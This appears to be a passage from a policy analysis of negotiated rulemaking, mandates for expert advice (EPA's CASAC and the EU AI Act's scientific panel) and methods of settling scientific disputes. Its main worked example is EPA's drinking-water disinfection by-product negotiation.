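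In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) was unconvinced by the existing literature on negotiated rulemaking, much of which consisted of case studies, some by participants. He examined how all federal agencies had used the procedure over thirteen years, with special attention to EPA, which had used it most. He compared negotiated rules with conventional ones on how long they took and how often they faced court challenges, and concluded that negotiation saved no appreciable time and did not reduce the rate of litigation.

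Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that the procedure had been more successful than Coglianese's research concluded. They disagree partly over which cases to count, which makes a large difference when there are so few. Of the eight negotiations Kerwin and Langbein studied, for example, seven had led to final EPA rules, and opponents had challenged three of those rules in court. But the committee on injecting hazardous waste underground had failed to reach consensus, and the challenge to the fuels rule concerned issues that its committee had not negotiated. Excluding those two leaves only the challenge to the rule on asbestos in schools, which EPA won.

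| What one counts | Rules | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges to any rule that followed a negotiation | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Challenges to rules whose committee reached agreement | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Challenges to something the committee had agreed | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Successful challenges to something the committee had agreed | 0 of 6 | 0% |

All four rates are correct. An agency deciding whether to start a negotiation should look at the first, because it cannot know in advance whether the committee will agree or what it will leave out. The third is a fairer test of whether people stand by their agreements. Any comparison with ordinary rules has to use the same counting method. With six or seven cases, a single lawsuit changes the rate by about 15 percentage points.

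Coglianese himself warned that a court petition does not show that the process leading up to it failed. He measured time and litigation because, on his reading of the legislative history, advocates had mainly promised to reduce them. But Freeman and Langbein thought, from the early literature, that advocates had mainly promised better rules and greater legitimacy, and that lower costs were incidental.

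### Satisfaction and legitimacy

The first phase of Kerwin and Langbein's research, which used interviews from 1995, covered only negotiated rules. The second phase added EPA rules written through conventional rulemaking. Freeman and Langbein report that people who had negotiated said they learned more, thought more highly of the resulting rule and were more satisfied than people who had taken part in conventional rulemaking. The agency was about equally responsive to outside parties in both processes.

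Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit", meaning that a rule is more acceptable to those involved in developing it. Participants rated the process higher when they thought the rule was efficient and good for their own organisation, but negotiation still had an advantage after Freeman and Langbein allowed for both factors. They recommend that agencies negotiate more often.

The ratings in the first phase ran from −5 to 5. The process as a whole scored 2.1 on average, but EPA's representatives gave it 2.9 and environmental groups only 0.3. The resources needed to take part may explain some of the difference. Participants said that a negotiation used 26 per cent of their organisation's resources on average, and environmental groups said 50 per cent, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Overall, 78 per cent of respondents thought the benefits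 had exceeded the costs.

Respondents also rated the scientific analysis behind their rule, and the average across all eight rules was 1.6. The underground injection rule, whose negotiation had failed, scored 1.8, well above the 1.0 for asbestos in schools, where the committee had agreed. The injection score comes from at most six interviews, too few to conclude that failure improves the science. But nothing in these ratings suggests that consensus and good evidence go together.

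Freeman and Langbein acknowledge that the study measured perceptions and did not establish that negotiated rules were objectively better. They consider the possibility that people who had given up months of their time convinced themselves that the result was good, and reply that the satisfaction is valuable whatever its cause. That is a fair reply if the aim is to get people to accept a rule, but it does not show whether the rule will reduce pollution, because satisfied negotiators could all be wrong about that.

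The samples are another weakness. Kerwin and Langbein had planned about 20 interviews for each negotiation but completed about 13, with only six for underground injection and seven for woodstoves. They dropped a ninth case, on protecting farmworkers, because they could not find enough of the participants. Some interviewees were recalling meetings from nearly a decade earlier. The interviews also could not capture the views of people who had not taken part in the negotiations.

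A more serious problem, which also affects Coglianese's comparison, is that EPA did not choose at random which rules to negotiate. Participants most often said that it had chosen a rule because the issues were simple and clear, which would tend to make negotiation look good, but they also mentioned a high level of conflict, which would tend to have the opposite effect. Freeman and Langbein report that the higher satisfaction did not depend on the type of rule, but statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. To find out what negotiation itself contributes, an agency would have to choose at random which suitable rules to negotiate.

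### When the law requires negotiation

Congress has sometimes required agencies to negotiate their rules. The best-known example is the Higher Education Act, under which the Department of Education must negotiate its rules on federal student aid. Before negotiating, the department must seek advice from students, colleges, lenders, loan servicers and others, which in practice means holding public hearings. It can skip negotiation only if it finds that negotiating would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and it must publish its reasons.

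One of the department's committees reached agreement in spring 2019 after three months of sessions, which *Negotiated Rulemaking Reaches Consensus* (Dowd and Poulin, 2019) called a surprise. An earlier committee had failed to reach consensus on "borrower defense", which concerns canceling student loans when a college has misled its students, and in September 2019 the department issued its own rule, replacing one from the Obama administration.

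The department's freedom to do this affects the bargaining from the beginning. Susan Rose-Ackerman, a critic of the procedure whose argument Kerwin and Langbein discuss, held that negotiation can work only if the parties can predict what the agency will do without an agreement. Kerwin and Langbein see a difficulty with this, because a party that likes the agency's probable text has a reason to make the talks fail. For instance, lenders who expect the department to favour them can refuse every compromise, and under a unanimity rule a single refusal blocks agreement.

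Compulsory negotiation can still succeed. Carey cites two rules that were reached by consensus, a 2016 rule on housing grants for Native American tribes and a 2012 rule on reporting wholesale pork prices. For the pork rule, Congress had named the interests that must have seats, including pig producers, meat packers and retailers, and had set a 180-day deadline for recommendations. Those parties disagreed about money and paperwork, so they could compromise much more easily than parties who disagree about whether the government should forgive a student's debt at all.

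### Why agencies seldom choose it

Few agencies now negotiate a rule unless the law requires it. The procedure was somewhat popular in the 1990s, but the Administrative Conference found that by the early 2000s agencies were using it less than its supporters had anticipated. The Conference cites several histories of the decline, including Peter Schuck and Steven Kochevar's *Reg Neg Redux* (2014). By 2017 the Conference saw a modest revival at some agencies, but in 2021 Carey still found little voluntary use.

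Cost is the most obvious deterrent to negotiated rulemaking. The median participant in the EPA negotiations reported 490 hours of professional staff time, and a few organisations spent more than a million dollars on research or lawyers. An agency must pay its share up front, while any savings come later and, if Coglianese is right, may never come. A negotiating committee must usually also comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a formal charter and open meetings. The Administrative Conference wants Congress to lift the chartering and reporting requirements while keeping the meetings public.

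The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules to make sure they fit the president's priorities. It has less room to ask for changes once a committee of outside interests has agreed on every word, and Carey reports that some observers attribute the decline of negotiated rulemaking to the office's lack of enthusiasm for it. The procedure also lost its main promoter in 1995, when Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference, which did not return until 2010.

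An agency can find out what people know more cheaply by holding a technical workshop or publishing an early request for information, neither of which requires anyone to agree. If the agency only wants to know whether a proposed test is workable, a two-day workshop with the laboratories that would run it will often be enough. A committee makes more sense when the agency also needs the parties to accept the result and has reason to think they would rather settle than wait for the agency to decide.

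## What it means to require expert input

A regulator that holds a technical workshop can ignore everything it hears there. Rules that require expert input limit that freedom to widely varying degrees. Some only require experts to be present, while others let them delay a document that everyone else has approved.

### Five degrees of obligation

The lightest kind of mandate makes experts ordinary members of the drafting group, so the other members can outvote them. ISO uses this form and does not start a new project until enough national bodies have promised to send experts. This rule ensures that somebody qualified takes part, but it does not affect whose arguments prevail.

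A duty to consult requires drafters to ask for advice before they finish, but they may then disregard it without giving reasons. The European Commission has this duty when writing common specifications under the AI Act, for which it must consult the Act's advisory forum.

Under a duty to respond, drafters must obtain expert advice and explain in writing why they depart from it, if they do. The US Clean Air Act lets EPA decide what air quality standards to set, but requires it to explain the reasons for any important difference between a proposed standard and its scientific committee's recommendations.

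Experts have even more influence when they write the text themselves, as independent experts did for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Everyone else then has to argue for changes to the experts' draft.

In the strongest form of the requirement, a text cannot take effect unless the experts accept it. The Commission's check of finished AI standards comes close, but consultants only examine the text and officials make the final decision. Under a pure expert veto, nobody could overrule the experts, even on how much risk is acceptable.

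The legal form doesn't always predict how much influence experts will have. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, compares four American disputes, including one over Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. EPA's pesticide staff concluded that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market promptly. The agency's outside advisory panel thought all the animal studies were too flawed to support a numerical risk estimate. The panel could only advise, but in effect it exercised a veto, because EPA felt it had to ask the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more tests.

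Uniroyal's tests later appeared to support the staff's original view. An environmental group published its own risk assessment, based partly on studies the panel had rejected, and the public trusted it more than EPA's. Uniroyal withdrew Alar under consumer pressure. The panel may well have been right that the early studies were weak, even if the chemical was dangerous. But when experts insist on better evidence, they are in practice also deciding that the product stays on sale in the meantime.

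### The Clean Air Act's scientific committee

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026), the committee independently advises the head of the agency on the technical basis for national air quality standards, which limit pollutants such as ozone and soot in outdoor air.

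EPA's early dealings with outside scientists went badly. In the late 1970s, its official advisory panel criticized the data and reasoning behind a proposed ozone standard. EPA then sought advice from a separate, more sympathetic committee led by Carl Shy, whom Jasanoff describes as a "pro-health" scientist. The agency also argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy question, which it could settle without scientific review.

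This led to a lawsuit, *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle*. In 1981 the court held that EPA's failure to fully consult its official panel, as required, was serious but not enough by itself to overturn a standard that otherwise seemed to have adequate support, so the standard remained in place.

In the next ozone review, EPA consulted CASAC at least twice, first on the document that assessed the science and later on the staff paper that gave the reasons for the proposed limit. It also let the committee discuss what counted as an adverse health effect and how to estimate risk. CASAC eventually supported the method of risk assessment that had troubled the earlier panel. Jasanoff concludes from transcripts of the committee's meetings that the less adversarial setting helped. But EPA had also improved the method in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much the discussions contributed.

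A duty to respond matters most when an agency and its expert committee still disagree. Suppose CASAC recommends a limit of 65 units and EPA proposes 70. EPA must publish its reasons for the higher figure, and anyone who challenges the rule in court can compare those reasons with the committee's. EPA has no difference to explain if it proposes 65, so the duty gives it an incentive to follow the advice, provided that judges give weight to the committee's views.

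Courts seem to give weight to expert advice. In Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer recalls having called consistency with CASAC's advice "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". This is probably too strong, since the ozone standard survived without full consultation, but it suggests how much the advice can help an agency that expects a lawsuit.

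### When the members change

An administration that dislikes the committee's advice can replace its members. In 2021, EPA's new administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the members appointed under President Trump. He then named seven people, including two he had just dismissed, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*.

The next purge came in January 2025, days into Trump's second term. E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* reports that it removed every member of CASAC and of the Science Advisory Board, a larger panel that advises EPA on other rules. EPA said it wanted to reverse the politicisation of the two boards under President Biden. CASAC had no members until 9 March 2026, so for more than 13 months it could give EPA no advice to respond to.

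*Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the seven new members is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee and many had been nominated. The chair, Tony Cox, is a consultant who had held the post before. Two members work for state environmental agencies, one for the steelmaker Nucor and one for Orion Engineered Carbons. EPA said the state appointments would give its fellow regulators a stronger voice.

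The physician's seat drew particular criticism. The law requires one of the seven members to be a physician, and for 50 years the seat had gone to lung specialists, heart specialists and others who had researched the health effects of air pollution. Joselow (2026) reports in *Eye Doctor Named Air Pollution Advisory Board Draws Pushback* that EPA gave it to Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist and political commentator. An ophthalmologist is a physician, so the appointment meets the requirement as Joselow describes it. Legislators who want a physician with knowledge of air pollution and the lungs have to write that into the law.

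EPA did appoint academics to its Science Advisory Board. Of the 37 new members it named in April 2026, 21 came from academia and five represented industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026).

These dismissals didn't change EPA's duty to explain itself when it departs from CASAC's advice. But an agency that appoints advisers who already agree with it will seldom have a disagreement to explain. EPA doesn't even need to dismiss anyone if it can wait, because the current members' two-year terms all end together. The lawyer writing for Mondaq asks whether judicial deference to the boards will survive the repeated upheavals. Arguably, courts shouldn't defer to the boards if a change of president is enough to change their advice.

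Congress could stagger the members' terms, allow dismissal only for misconduct, and reserve the physician's seat for someone who has done relevant research. These measures would make the committee harder to pack, but they would also make it harder to replace members if the committee were already packed.

### The AI Act's scientific panel and advisory forum

The AI Act provides for two advisory bodies besides the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission appointed the members of both on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

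| | Scientific panel (Article 68) | Advisory forum (Article 67) |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 60 independent experts | 174 people from academia, civil society and industry, with permanent seats for two EU agencies and the three European standards organisations |
| **Main subject** | General-purpose AI models and their systemic risks | The whole Act, including standardisation |
| **How it acts** | Advises the AI Office and national authorities; can issue alerts on its own judgement | Prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks |
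| **Power over the text of a standard** | None | None |

The scientific panel's main power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority must approve the alert, which has to state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The alert itself does not oblige the developer to do anything, but the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request safety measures. It can also designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings stricter duties.

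The panel can also ask for information from a developer, but only through the Commission. At least a third of the panel's members (20 when the panel is full) must authorise the request, and the AI Office may refuse it. The panel also advises on which models to classify as risky and helps develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks. Its experts may evaluate models under Article 92.

The advisory forum has a broader membership and weaker powers. The Commission chose the forum's members from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the forum to meet at least twice a year and allows it to set up subgroups.

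Neither body can approve, amend or block a standard. The forum comes closest, since the Commission must consult it when preparing a request for standards and when writing common specifications. But the committee that drafts the standard has no obligation to the forum. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members of the forum, so they will hear criticism of their standards there and can help shape any opinion it gives on those standards.

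The AI Board has a clearer mandate on standards. It can issue opinions on technical specifications and existing standards, under a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*. But the Board consists of government representatives, so its opinions are more a political check than a scientific one.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July, leaves Articles 67, 68 and 90 unchanged. It changes some neighbouring provisions, including the one on the fees that member states may have to pay for the scientific panel's experts. It also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. When the Commission assesses a code of practice, it must now take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, but the regulation imposes no such duty towards the scientific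 panel.

The panel could still influence standards informally. A standards committee might adopt an evaluation method that the panel helped develop, or a panel member could join the committee through a national standards body. In either case, the committee would be free to reject the science.

### Does the question have a technical answer?

The argument for requiring expert input has three premises: the question has a technical answer, somebody can identify qualified and independent people to answer it, and the drafters would otherwise ignore them. If all three are true, forcing the drafters to listen should improve the text.

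Jasanoff mainly challenges the assumption about technical answers. She argues that the most troublesome disputes in regulation lie in a "grey zone" between science and policy. She draws on social studies of science, according to which scientists partly negotiate how to interpret their observations and which methods to trust. On the traditional view, by contrast, scientists discover what nature is like by testing and replication, and can tell good science from bad by its accuracy.

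Equally competent experts can honestly give a regulator different answers about whether a study is sound. Molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may have different ideas of an adequately controlled experiment. Some scientists insist that an experiment have a control group studied at the same time, while others also accept data from earlier control groups.

Jasanoff says regulatory science is particularly prone to this. The important studies often cross disciplines and may be unpublished. University researchers can wait for more data, but a regulator may face a legal deadline. The money at stake also gives every side a reason to press for the interpretation that suits it.

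Experts also have to decide which mistakes are worse. Suppose one test for dangerous AI systems wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones and misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, while another wrongly flags 10 per cent and misses 5. Researchers can measure those rates, but they can't say which test is better without deciding how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Other technical questions don't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. For example, a test is defective if its results change every time someone repeats it.

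One response is to separate the technical part and give it to scientists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried this with the sweetener aspartame. A board of three scientists sat as judges, heard other scientists as witnesses and left the decision on approval to the agency. The board did fairly well at identifying where experts disagreed, and it wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overrode it and approved some uses. Critics alleged that the board had disciplinary and institutional biases, so separating the science did not make it look neutral.

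The FDA did better with sulfites, which food producers use to prevent discolouration. After reports of severe allergic reactions, including some deaths, the agency commissioned an expert panel to assess the risk. In a draft, the panel recommended warning labels for restaurants and markets. It then held a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and scientists. The panel came to think that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere, so it recommended banning sulfites in some foods, notably fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed and met no serious opposition.

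Jasanoff concludes that negotiation between scientists and officials works better than adversarial hearings. She would keep the scientists institutionally separate from the policymakers but let them discuss questions that mix science and policy. This seems sensible, although the evidence is thin. She has four cases, and she judges success largely by whether people accepted the outcome, so a panel that reassured everyone about a dangerous additive could also have counted as a success.

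*Science in Regulation* (Wagner, 2013), a study of five regulatory programmes at three US agencies, also finds the line between science and policy blurred. Wagner proposes that agencies make their choices explicit. An agency would first identify the policy questions that science can inform, then set its criteria for weighing studies before it reviews them. After summarising the evidence, it would state the remaining uncertainties and show how other plausible assumptions might change the decision. Wagner thought this approach still too novel to count as best practice, but it would suit a standards committee because members who disagree about acceptable risk could see whether they also disagree about the facts.

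### Who chooses the experts?

A mandate also assumes that somebody can identify people who are both qualified and independent. Regulated firms have an interest in choosing these people themselves. They sometimes convene "blue ribbon panels" of eminent specialists, who review a disputed question and issue a joint opinion. The legal scholars Thomas McGarity and Wendy Wagner criticise the practice in *Bending Science* (2008), which has a chapter on how interest groups assemble experts to advance an outcome they already favour.

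A company can fill a panel with honest, well-qualified experts who all hold a minority view. Suppose 100 specialists are competent to judge whether a chemical is dangerous, and 20 of them doubt that it is. Seven specialists drawn at random would all be doubters about once in 200,000 draws. A company that has read the specialists' papers can pick seven doubters deliberately. Its panel will be unanimous, and every member may sincerely believe the conclusion, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from that unanimity about what specialists in general think.

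This objection applies equally to panels that governments choose. EPA turned to Shy's committee on ozone because its official panel had given unwelcome advice, and an administrator who appoints all seven members of CASAC can likewise select for agreement. A sponsor can also influence a panel through the question it asks and the studies it supplies, and a list of members would not reveal either.

Jasanoff suggests choosing experts who span a representative range of scientific and philosophical positions. She reports that EPA did this successfully, though informally, for its Science Advisory Board, after scientists had vigorously rejected a proposal to give seats to designated representatives of industry, environmental groups and other interests. Jasanoff acknowledges that the informal method relies on the experience and integrity of the agency's staff. That reliance looks risky after the purges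 of 2021 and 2025.

### Would drafters ignore good advice?

The evidence on whether drafters would ignore experts is mixed. EPA's attempt to bypass its ozone advisers and the FDA's decision to override the aspartame board both support a mandate, but the FDA acted on the sulfites panel's nonbinding advice. An agency that expects criticism or a lawsuit already has reason to want respected scientists on its side. The case for a mandate is stronger where drafters have no such reason, for example because nobody outside the committee will see what the experts told them.

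The strongest mandate is not necessarily the best one, even if drafters do ignore good advice. The court in the ozone case showed how little a duty to consult can achieve when an agency faces no consequences for neglecting it. In the Alar case, by contrast, Jasanoff thinks the scientific assessment in effect took over the policymaker's role. A duty to respond to advice avoids both problems fairly well, but only if the drafters did not choose the advisers for agreeing with them.

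### When the developers know most

A person can easily have expertise without independence, or the reverse. An engineer at a steel company may know a great deal about industrial emissions, but her employer stands to lose money from a stricter limit. A professor with no financial interest in the limit may never have been inside a steelworks.

Expertise and independence conflict more sharply for frontier AI (the most capable models) because a few developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. An outside researcher can test a released model, but the developer knows how it trained the model, which safety measures failed and what its unreleased systems can do. Requiring the best-informed experts would therefore favour developers' staff, whom a requirement of complete independence would exclude.

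The AI Act's scientific panel prioritizes independence. Its members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Academics can meet this test, and University of Cambridge's *CFI members appointed to EU scientific panel* names three from the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. But the ban on contracts also seems to exclude outsiders whom developers pay to test their models, and they may know more about those models than any other outsiders.

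One way around this is for developers' staff to supply evidence and answer questions, and for independent experts to judge what the evidence implies. This works only if the experts can check what they receive. Wagner notes that American agencies have to rely on research by the companies they regulate, and that this research gets less scrutiny than work in scientific journals. She recommends that whoever submits a study should disclose whether its sponsor had a say in the design, the interpretation or the decision to publish. She also recommends that the underlying data be as accessible as data from publicly funded research, and that agencies reject unjustified claims of commercial secrecy.

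For an AI safety test, this would require a developer to say who designed the test and whether the developer could have suppressed the result. The independent experts would also need to see the failed runs and any earlier versions of the test. The AI Act does not give its scientific panel direct access to this material. If a developer declined to share it, the panel would have to go through the AI Office, which could refuse to help.

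## How disputes over evidence are settled

A committee has to work out what it disagrees about before it can choose a sensible way to resolve the dispute. If members disagree only about whether a laboratory made a mistake, repeating the test may settle the matter in a week. But members can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about a safety limit because some of them will tolerate more risk than others, and another study would not settle that disagreement.

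### Four kinds of disagreement

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, but it also reacts with natural organic matter to form unwanted by-products. One family of these, the trihalomethanes, includes chloroform, which causes cancer in some laboratory animals. A water company might report 90 micrograms of trihalomethanes per litre, and its customers might be worried.

They may disagree with the company about a fact, such as whether the sample contained 90 micrograms. A second laboratory can test the same water to find out.

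A company and its critic may trust the laboratory but disagree about how to measure the town's exposure to trihalomethanes. These chemicals form faster in warm water, and EPA's *Drinking Water; National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1994) describes a survey that found a median of 44 micrograms in summer and 30 in winter. If the company reports its average for the year and the critic tests in August, the company's figure will be lower, though both can be correct.

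Two epidemiologists can accept the figure of 90 micrograms, read the same papers, and still disagree about whether that amount causes cancer. The animals in laboratory studies receive large doses, and researchers who study people have to estimate what their subjects drank decades ago.

Finally, people may agree about the danger but disagree about how much of it to accept. If everyone expected one extra case of cancer among 10,000 lifelong residents, some would want less chlorine, while others would keep the current amount to prevent infections or save money. Researchers can estimate the consequences of each choice, but they can't say which one the town should prefer.

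Most disputes mix different kinds of question. Ozawa's *Recasting Science* (1991) describes how the Ethyl Corporation fought EPA's 1972 proposal to reduce lead in petrol. Ethyl contested both how closely lead in the air tracked lead in people's blood and what level of lead in blood was acceptable. The first is a question of fact and the second is largely about risk, but both were argued as science in the same lawsuit. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the court remarked that evidence "may be isolated that supports virtually any inference one might care to draw". Ozawa blames the procedure more than the parties, because when an agency has to justify a decision scientifically, anyone who dislikes the decision has a reason to attack the science.

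A purely factual dispute can end relatively quickly. In 1977, the official environmental statement for Westway, a highway planned for Manhattan, claimed that the stretch of river the highway would fill could not support significant aquatic life. A 13-month study then found 22 species of fish there. Ozawa attributes the project's collapse largely to delay, but says the fish studies finally ended it.

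### Methods that can change people's minds

Written comment is the cheapest method. Drafters publish a text, people send objections, and the drafters answer them and revise. This works well for catching errors and collecting facts the drafters lacked. When EPA published a rough version of its by-product rules in 1989, operators of water systems warned that changing their treatment could let more microbes through. Two years later, EPA put this trade-off first in its list of major issues, but the comments did not show how to resolve it. Written comment is much less effective at resolving conflicts than at revealing them, because commenters write to the drafters and never have to answer each other.

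In joint fact-finding, the opponents must agree with one another on the questions, the experts and the methods before anyone gathers the evidence. A full version has five steps.

1. The parties write down the factual questions on which their positions depend.
2. They choose experts whom all of them trust, or each names an expert and the experts work as a team.
3. They agree on the data, the methods and the main assumptions.
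4. The experts do the work and show their drafts to everyone.
5. The parties discuss what the results mean for the rule.

Agreeing on a method before seeing the result makes it harder for either side to call the method biased afterward. For instance, a developer and its critics who want to know whether an AI model helps novices with dangerous biology could first agree on the tasks, who the novices are, and how much help from the model would count as a concern. Joint fact-finding suits disputes about facts and methods. It fails if one party holds the data and won't release them, or if the result wouldn't change anyone's position. Ozawa adds that some groups have a reason to stay away because they do better under conventional procedures and may lose influence when the procedure changes.

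Parties who each bring their own draft tend to defend it. With a single negotiating text, a mediator or neutral drafter writes one version, everyone criticises it, and the drafter revises it until the parties can accept it. This helps when the parties disagree about how to act on the evidence, because they can trade a strict clause in one place for a lenient one in another. But it produces no new facts, and the drafter can steer the outcome.

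A committee can also defer its decision until someone has collected data. It should state what question the data will answer, who will collect them and by when. It also has to decide which rule applies in the meantime and what will happen if the parties still disagree once the data are in. If it leaves these last two points open, whoever prefers the current situation benefits from the delay and has no reason to hurry.

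### Methods that leave the disagreement in place

When a committee has to act while its members still disagree, it can adopt a text and publish the objections alongside it. Recorded dissent suits disagreements about inference and risk, because later readers can see which parts of the text rest on contested judgements. However, the majority can easily ignore an objection once it has been recorded.

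A vote is defensible when the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, because no expert can settle that question and the losers may accept being outnumbered. Voting is a bad way to determine whether a chemical causes cancer, and the losers of such a vote may refuse to follow the result.

An appeal to a higher authority, such as a minister or a court, can break a stalemate. The authority reviews the record and upholds the decision, changes it or sends it back. Appeals suit disputes about who may decide and by what rules. Judges usually ask whether an agency had reasonable grounds, which is easier to answer than whether it was right. The court in the Ethyl case eventually upheld EPA's rule without claiming that the evidence was conclusive. But the prospect of a hearing can make the dispute harder to settle, because each side gains by finding flaws in the other's claims. This is partly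 why Jasanoff prefers negotiation.

Regulators can also require a process instead of setting a numerical limit. American drinking-water law allows this when measuring a contaminant is not economically or technically feasible. The rule then specifies how a water company must treat the water, rather than how much of the contaminant may remain in it.

Chlorine turns organic matter in water into by-products, so EPA's 1994 proposal required many treatment plants to remove between 20 and 50 per cent of the organic carbon, depending on their water. Plants do this by adding chemicals such as alum, which make particles clump together and settle, and a larger dose removes more carbon. A plant with difficult water could use a test to set its own target instead. It would add alum in steps of 10 milligrams per litre until another step removed less than 0.3 milligrams of carbon. With the state's approval,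 the percentage it had removed by that point would become its target. In one of EPA's examples, a plant reached that point with 25 milligrams of alum and 26 per cent removal, so it did not have to add the 31 milligrams needed for the standard 30 per cent.

The duty to remove organic matter had the advantage that nobody needed to know which by-products were dangerous. Chemists had found 196 compounds attributable to chlorination in the water of ten utilities, and could not determine the structure of 128 of them. A limit has to name a chemical, but removing organic matter reduces many by-products at once, including unidentified ones. However, in water with a lot of bromide, the treatment could increase certain by-products containing bromine, whose risks were mostly unknown.

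Following a required process does not remove the need to measure accurately. EPA calculated that a laboratory would need to keep its error to about 0.1 milligrams to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 milligrams. When 26 federal and state laboratories tested a sample containing about 5 milligrams of carbon, their precision was only 0.33 milligrams. A single laboratory comparing its own samples might do better, and EPA asked for comments on this.

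The more basic problem is that a company can follow every step and still produce something unsafe. A duty to follow a process must also define when the company has done enough. The alum test does this, but a duty to "assess risks appropriately" does not, so, like any vague clause, it leaves the assessor to settle the dispute.

### The drinking-water negotiation

Since 1979, EPA had limited trihalomethanes to 100 micrograms per litre, but only in systems serving at least 10,000 people. By 1992 the agency wanted stricter rules and had agreed, in a court settlement, to propose them by June 1993. EPA's *Information Collection Rule* (1996) explains that the cheapest way to kill more microbes is usually to add more disinfectant, which creates more by-products, while the easiest way to reduce by-products is to add less. Water companies could switch to ozone or other disinfectants, but scientists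 knew less about their by-products.

EPA hired mediators, who interviewed more than 40 people and found that they disagreed about the size of the danger and doubted the available science. The mediators still recommended a negotiation. The negotiating committee had 18 members, from water suppliers, state and local government, and consumer and environmental groups, and met formally from November 1992 to June 1993.

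Much of the disagreement about health concerned a 1992 paper by Morris and colleagues, who pooled the results of ten earlier studies. They estimated that people who drank chlorinated water were 21 per cent more likely to get bladder cancer and 38 per cent more likely to get rectal cancer. If chlorination caused the whole increase, it would account for roughly 10,000 cancer cases a year in the United States.

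Some negotiators valued the analysis and argued that the studies of people and the animal experiments together gave enough reason to believe that by-products raised the risk of cancer in some towns. Others thought it wrong to combine studies with such different designs. Four of the studies relied on death certificates, with little information about what people had drunk or whether they smoked. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot correct a bias in the original studies. The International Agency for Research on Cancer considered the evidence inadequate. The International Society for Environmental Epidemiology reported general agreement that recent studies had strengthened the evidence for a link with bladder cancer, but found the link with colon cancer unconvincing.

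The committee did not settle this dispute and instead worked together on questions it had a better chance of answering. Twenty-three specialists explained the health evidence and the treatment options at a two-day workshop in early November 1992. The committee then set up a technologies working group to estimate what each treatment would achieve and cost. Equipment and chemical suppliers without a seat on the committee could take part. EPA also paid for three experts to advise the participants, mainly those whose organisations had no scientists. This addressed a common complaint about the agency's earlier negotiations.

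The working group's estimates made it possible for members to accept limits without agreeing on how many cancers chlorine caused. The law requires EPA to set a limit as close to the health goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For probable carcinogens the goal is zero, so the limit depends on what treatment can do. The group's model predicted that, with extra coagulant, 90 per cent of the relevant systems could get down to 58 micrograms of trihalomethanes and 37 of haloacetic acids, another family of by-products. It assumed that a careful company would aim for 80 per cent of any limit. Limits of 80 and 60 micrograms would give targets of 64 and 48, which most systems could meet. Limits as low as about 73 and 46 could have been justified in the same way, so the committee still had to exercise some judgement in choosing 80 and 60.

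Participants proposed 16 regulatory options in December and merged them into three in January. EPA's staff turned the three into a single text, which the committee used to reach an agreement in principle in late February. The agreement included the interim limits, a large programme of data collection, and a second negotiation once the results were in. The members could not agree on whether to require more expensive carbon filters or membranes straight away, so they left that for the second negotiation and had large utilities with high levels of organic carbon test the technologies first.

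The members who wanted stricter limits worried that the others might never come back for the second stage. At its March meeting, the committee therefore added what it called a backstop. EPA would immediately propose second-stage limits of 40 and 30 micrograms for large systems that used surface water, such as rivers and lakes. If a utility stayed away from the next negotiation, those limits would remain proposed. One member withdrew at the March meeting, and the rest had signed by June 1994.

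### What the data changed

The data arrived late. The committee had scheduled the largest systems to start monitoring in October 1994, but EPA did not publish the final data-collection rule until May 1996, with monitoring to begin in early 1997. About 500 utilities were to sample every month for 18 months, at a cost of $130 million, and EPA would put the results online so that anyone could analyse them.

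EPA issued the first-stage limits in December 1998, before it could make much use of these data. It estimated that the rule would affect 116 million households and that 95 per cent of them would pay less than an extra dollar a month. The new data mattered for the second stage. EPA's *M/DBP Stakeholder Meeting* (1998) describes how technical groups prepared to use the data to estimate the effects of possible rules. EPA proposed the second-stage rule in August 2003 and issued it in January 2006.

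| | Trihalomethanes (micrograms per litre) | Five haloacetic acids (micrograms per litre) | What must meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 rule | 100 | No limit | Annual average for the whole system |
| First stage, final in 1998 | 80 | 60 | Annual average for the whole system |
| Backstop, proposed in 1994 | 40 | 30 | Never took effect |
| Second stage, final in 2006 | 80 | 60 | Annual average at each sampling location |

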